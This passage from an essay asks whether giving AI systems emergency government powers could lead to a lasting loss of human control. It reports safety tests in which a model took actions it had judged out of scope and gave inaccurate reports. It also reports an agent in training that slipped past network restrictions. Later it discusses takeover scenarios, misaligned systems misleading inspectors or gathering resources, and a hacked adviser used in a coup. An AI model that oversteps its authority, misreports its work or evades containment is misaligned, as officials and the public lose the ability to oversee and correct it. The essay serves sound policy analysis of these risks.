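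Emergency services would face the same difficulty. They would want a system that tries a second bus company when the first doesn't answer, but a system that persistent might also send buses it wasn't authorised to use. A buyer who tested only how many evacuations a system completed could choose the one most likely to exceed its authority.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found related behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model completed unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for example on the grounds that it was harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards,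 and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

These findings are good evidence that a written instruction to stay within limits isn't enough. If the mayor tells an agent not to close the hospital road, the town should also make sure the agent's credentials can't operate the barrier on that road. The inaccurate reports are at least as worrying in a crisis adviser, because a mayor may have no other account of what the system did overnight.

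The findings are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. None of these agents was advising a government in an emergency, and a system that can only display a forecast can't break into anything. The Hugging Face agents overstepped while working on a task people had given them, which is different from seeking lasting control. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can still hold back a model that fails its tests.

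However, people were slow to stop at least one incident. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If a system controlling road barriers went wrong during a flood, people could die during a delay that long.

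### Could people still take the authority back?

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux explains why people might never regain control. They may have lost the necessary skills, removing the AI systems may be costly, and systems that were fully in charge would have to agree to give power back. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled this loss of control using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They examined which combinations of people and AI systems could settle a matter, and how those combinations changed as AI took on a larger role.

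For example, a threshold can arise in a five-member council that decides by majority. If software holds two of the seats, the three people on the council can still outvote it, but only if they all agree. Once software holds three seats, the people can't pass anything without a vote from the software, including a motion to take the seats back.

The example leaves out the electricity supply, which the outvoted members could still cut off. In practice, people may find removing a system too disruptive long before it becomes impossible, as the town might after dismissing its wardens. If switching a system off meant weeks of blackouts, a government that distrusted it could still put off doing so year after year.

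The difficulty of removing a system also depends on who would resist. After an obvious mistake, almost everyone wants the system gone, and faulty software doesn't defend itself. A ruler who benefits from a system will defend it, and strikes may not change his mind if his government no longer needs the strikers. A misaligned system might mislead inspectors or acquire resources without their knowledge. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The paper also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It is about emergencies that AI causes, but its warning applies at least as well to a system that already has emergency authority.

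Governments withdrew or narrowed most of their pandemic systems, but this is only partly reassuring, because those governments still needed employers, police officers and voters to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most brutal states of the past depended on people and could eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that dependence, so history may be a poor guide to how easily people could regain control of a state that ran mostly on AI.

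### Objections

Governments have taken advice from human experts for centuries, and the experts have rarely ended up in charge, partly because a ruler can also consult their rivals. The Tang emperors' eunuchs were an exception. But a single AI model could advise every ministry at once and make the same mistake in each. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells the officers a coup already has broad support. The comparison with human experts is therefore reassuring if a government keeps several independent sources of advice, but much less so if it relies on one system.

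A second objection is that people who obtain emergency powers tend to guard them. A president who has fought for such powers is unlikely to hand them to an AI system deliberately, and he has every reason to keep a way of switching it off. But he could lose real authority without noticing if the system supplied all his options. He may also prefer obedient software to officials who can refuse him, which would make rule by a small group more likely.

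The third objection is that governments may give AI authority in calm times, which would make emergencies matter less than the argument assumes. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. In 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to have AI agents run much of its government's work. Neither government needed an emergency to justify these steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden one.

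These two announcements don't show how much authority AI has. Officials may still check and reject Diella's choices despite its title of minister, and a plan may change before anyone carries it out. But the objection is strong, because the Dutch student-grant office had already moved decisions from officials to computers without any emergency. If governments give AI most of its authority through ordinary budgets and procurement, limits on emergency powers won't address most of the problem.

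Emergencies probably still matter for some kinds of authority, such as the power to confine people or fire missiles. Mistakes in using these powers do harm that nobody can fully undo, whereas a council can cancel a bad contract. Voters would normally resist giving software such powers, but they may accept it during a war or an epidemic. A government that already uses AI agents for licences and benefits in calm times could also give them emergency duties overnight.

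### The weakest premise

The last premise, that people will be unable to take the authority back, is the weakest, because no society has yet permanently lost the ability to withdraw authority from software. The other premises all have at least a partial precedent. Armies already rely on AI in war, Israel's phone tracking confined people to their homes, France wrote some of its emergency powers into permanent law, and officials in Henan used health codes against bank depositors.

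If a government had replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed one leader, the lack of a precedent would mean little, and the last premise would be quite plausible. It would still be doubtful whether any government would go that far and whether AI could do all that work. An emergency might help a leader take the final steps, but he would first have to spend years buying AI systems and dismissing staff, which other people could see and oppose.

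Rule by a small group is the most credible of the three routes to a permanent catastrophe. A mistaken system could kill a great many people, but unless it controlled something like nuclear weapons, the survivors could probably switch it off. A misaligned system would have to gain power and keep it against the wishes of nearly everyone, whereas a ruler starts with legal authority and can use an emergency to ask for more.
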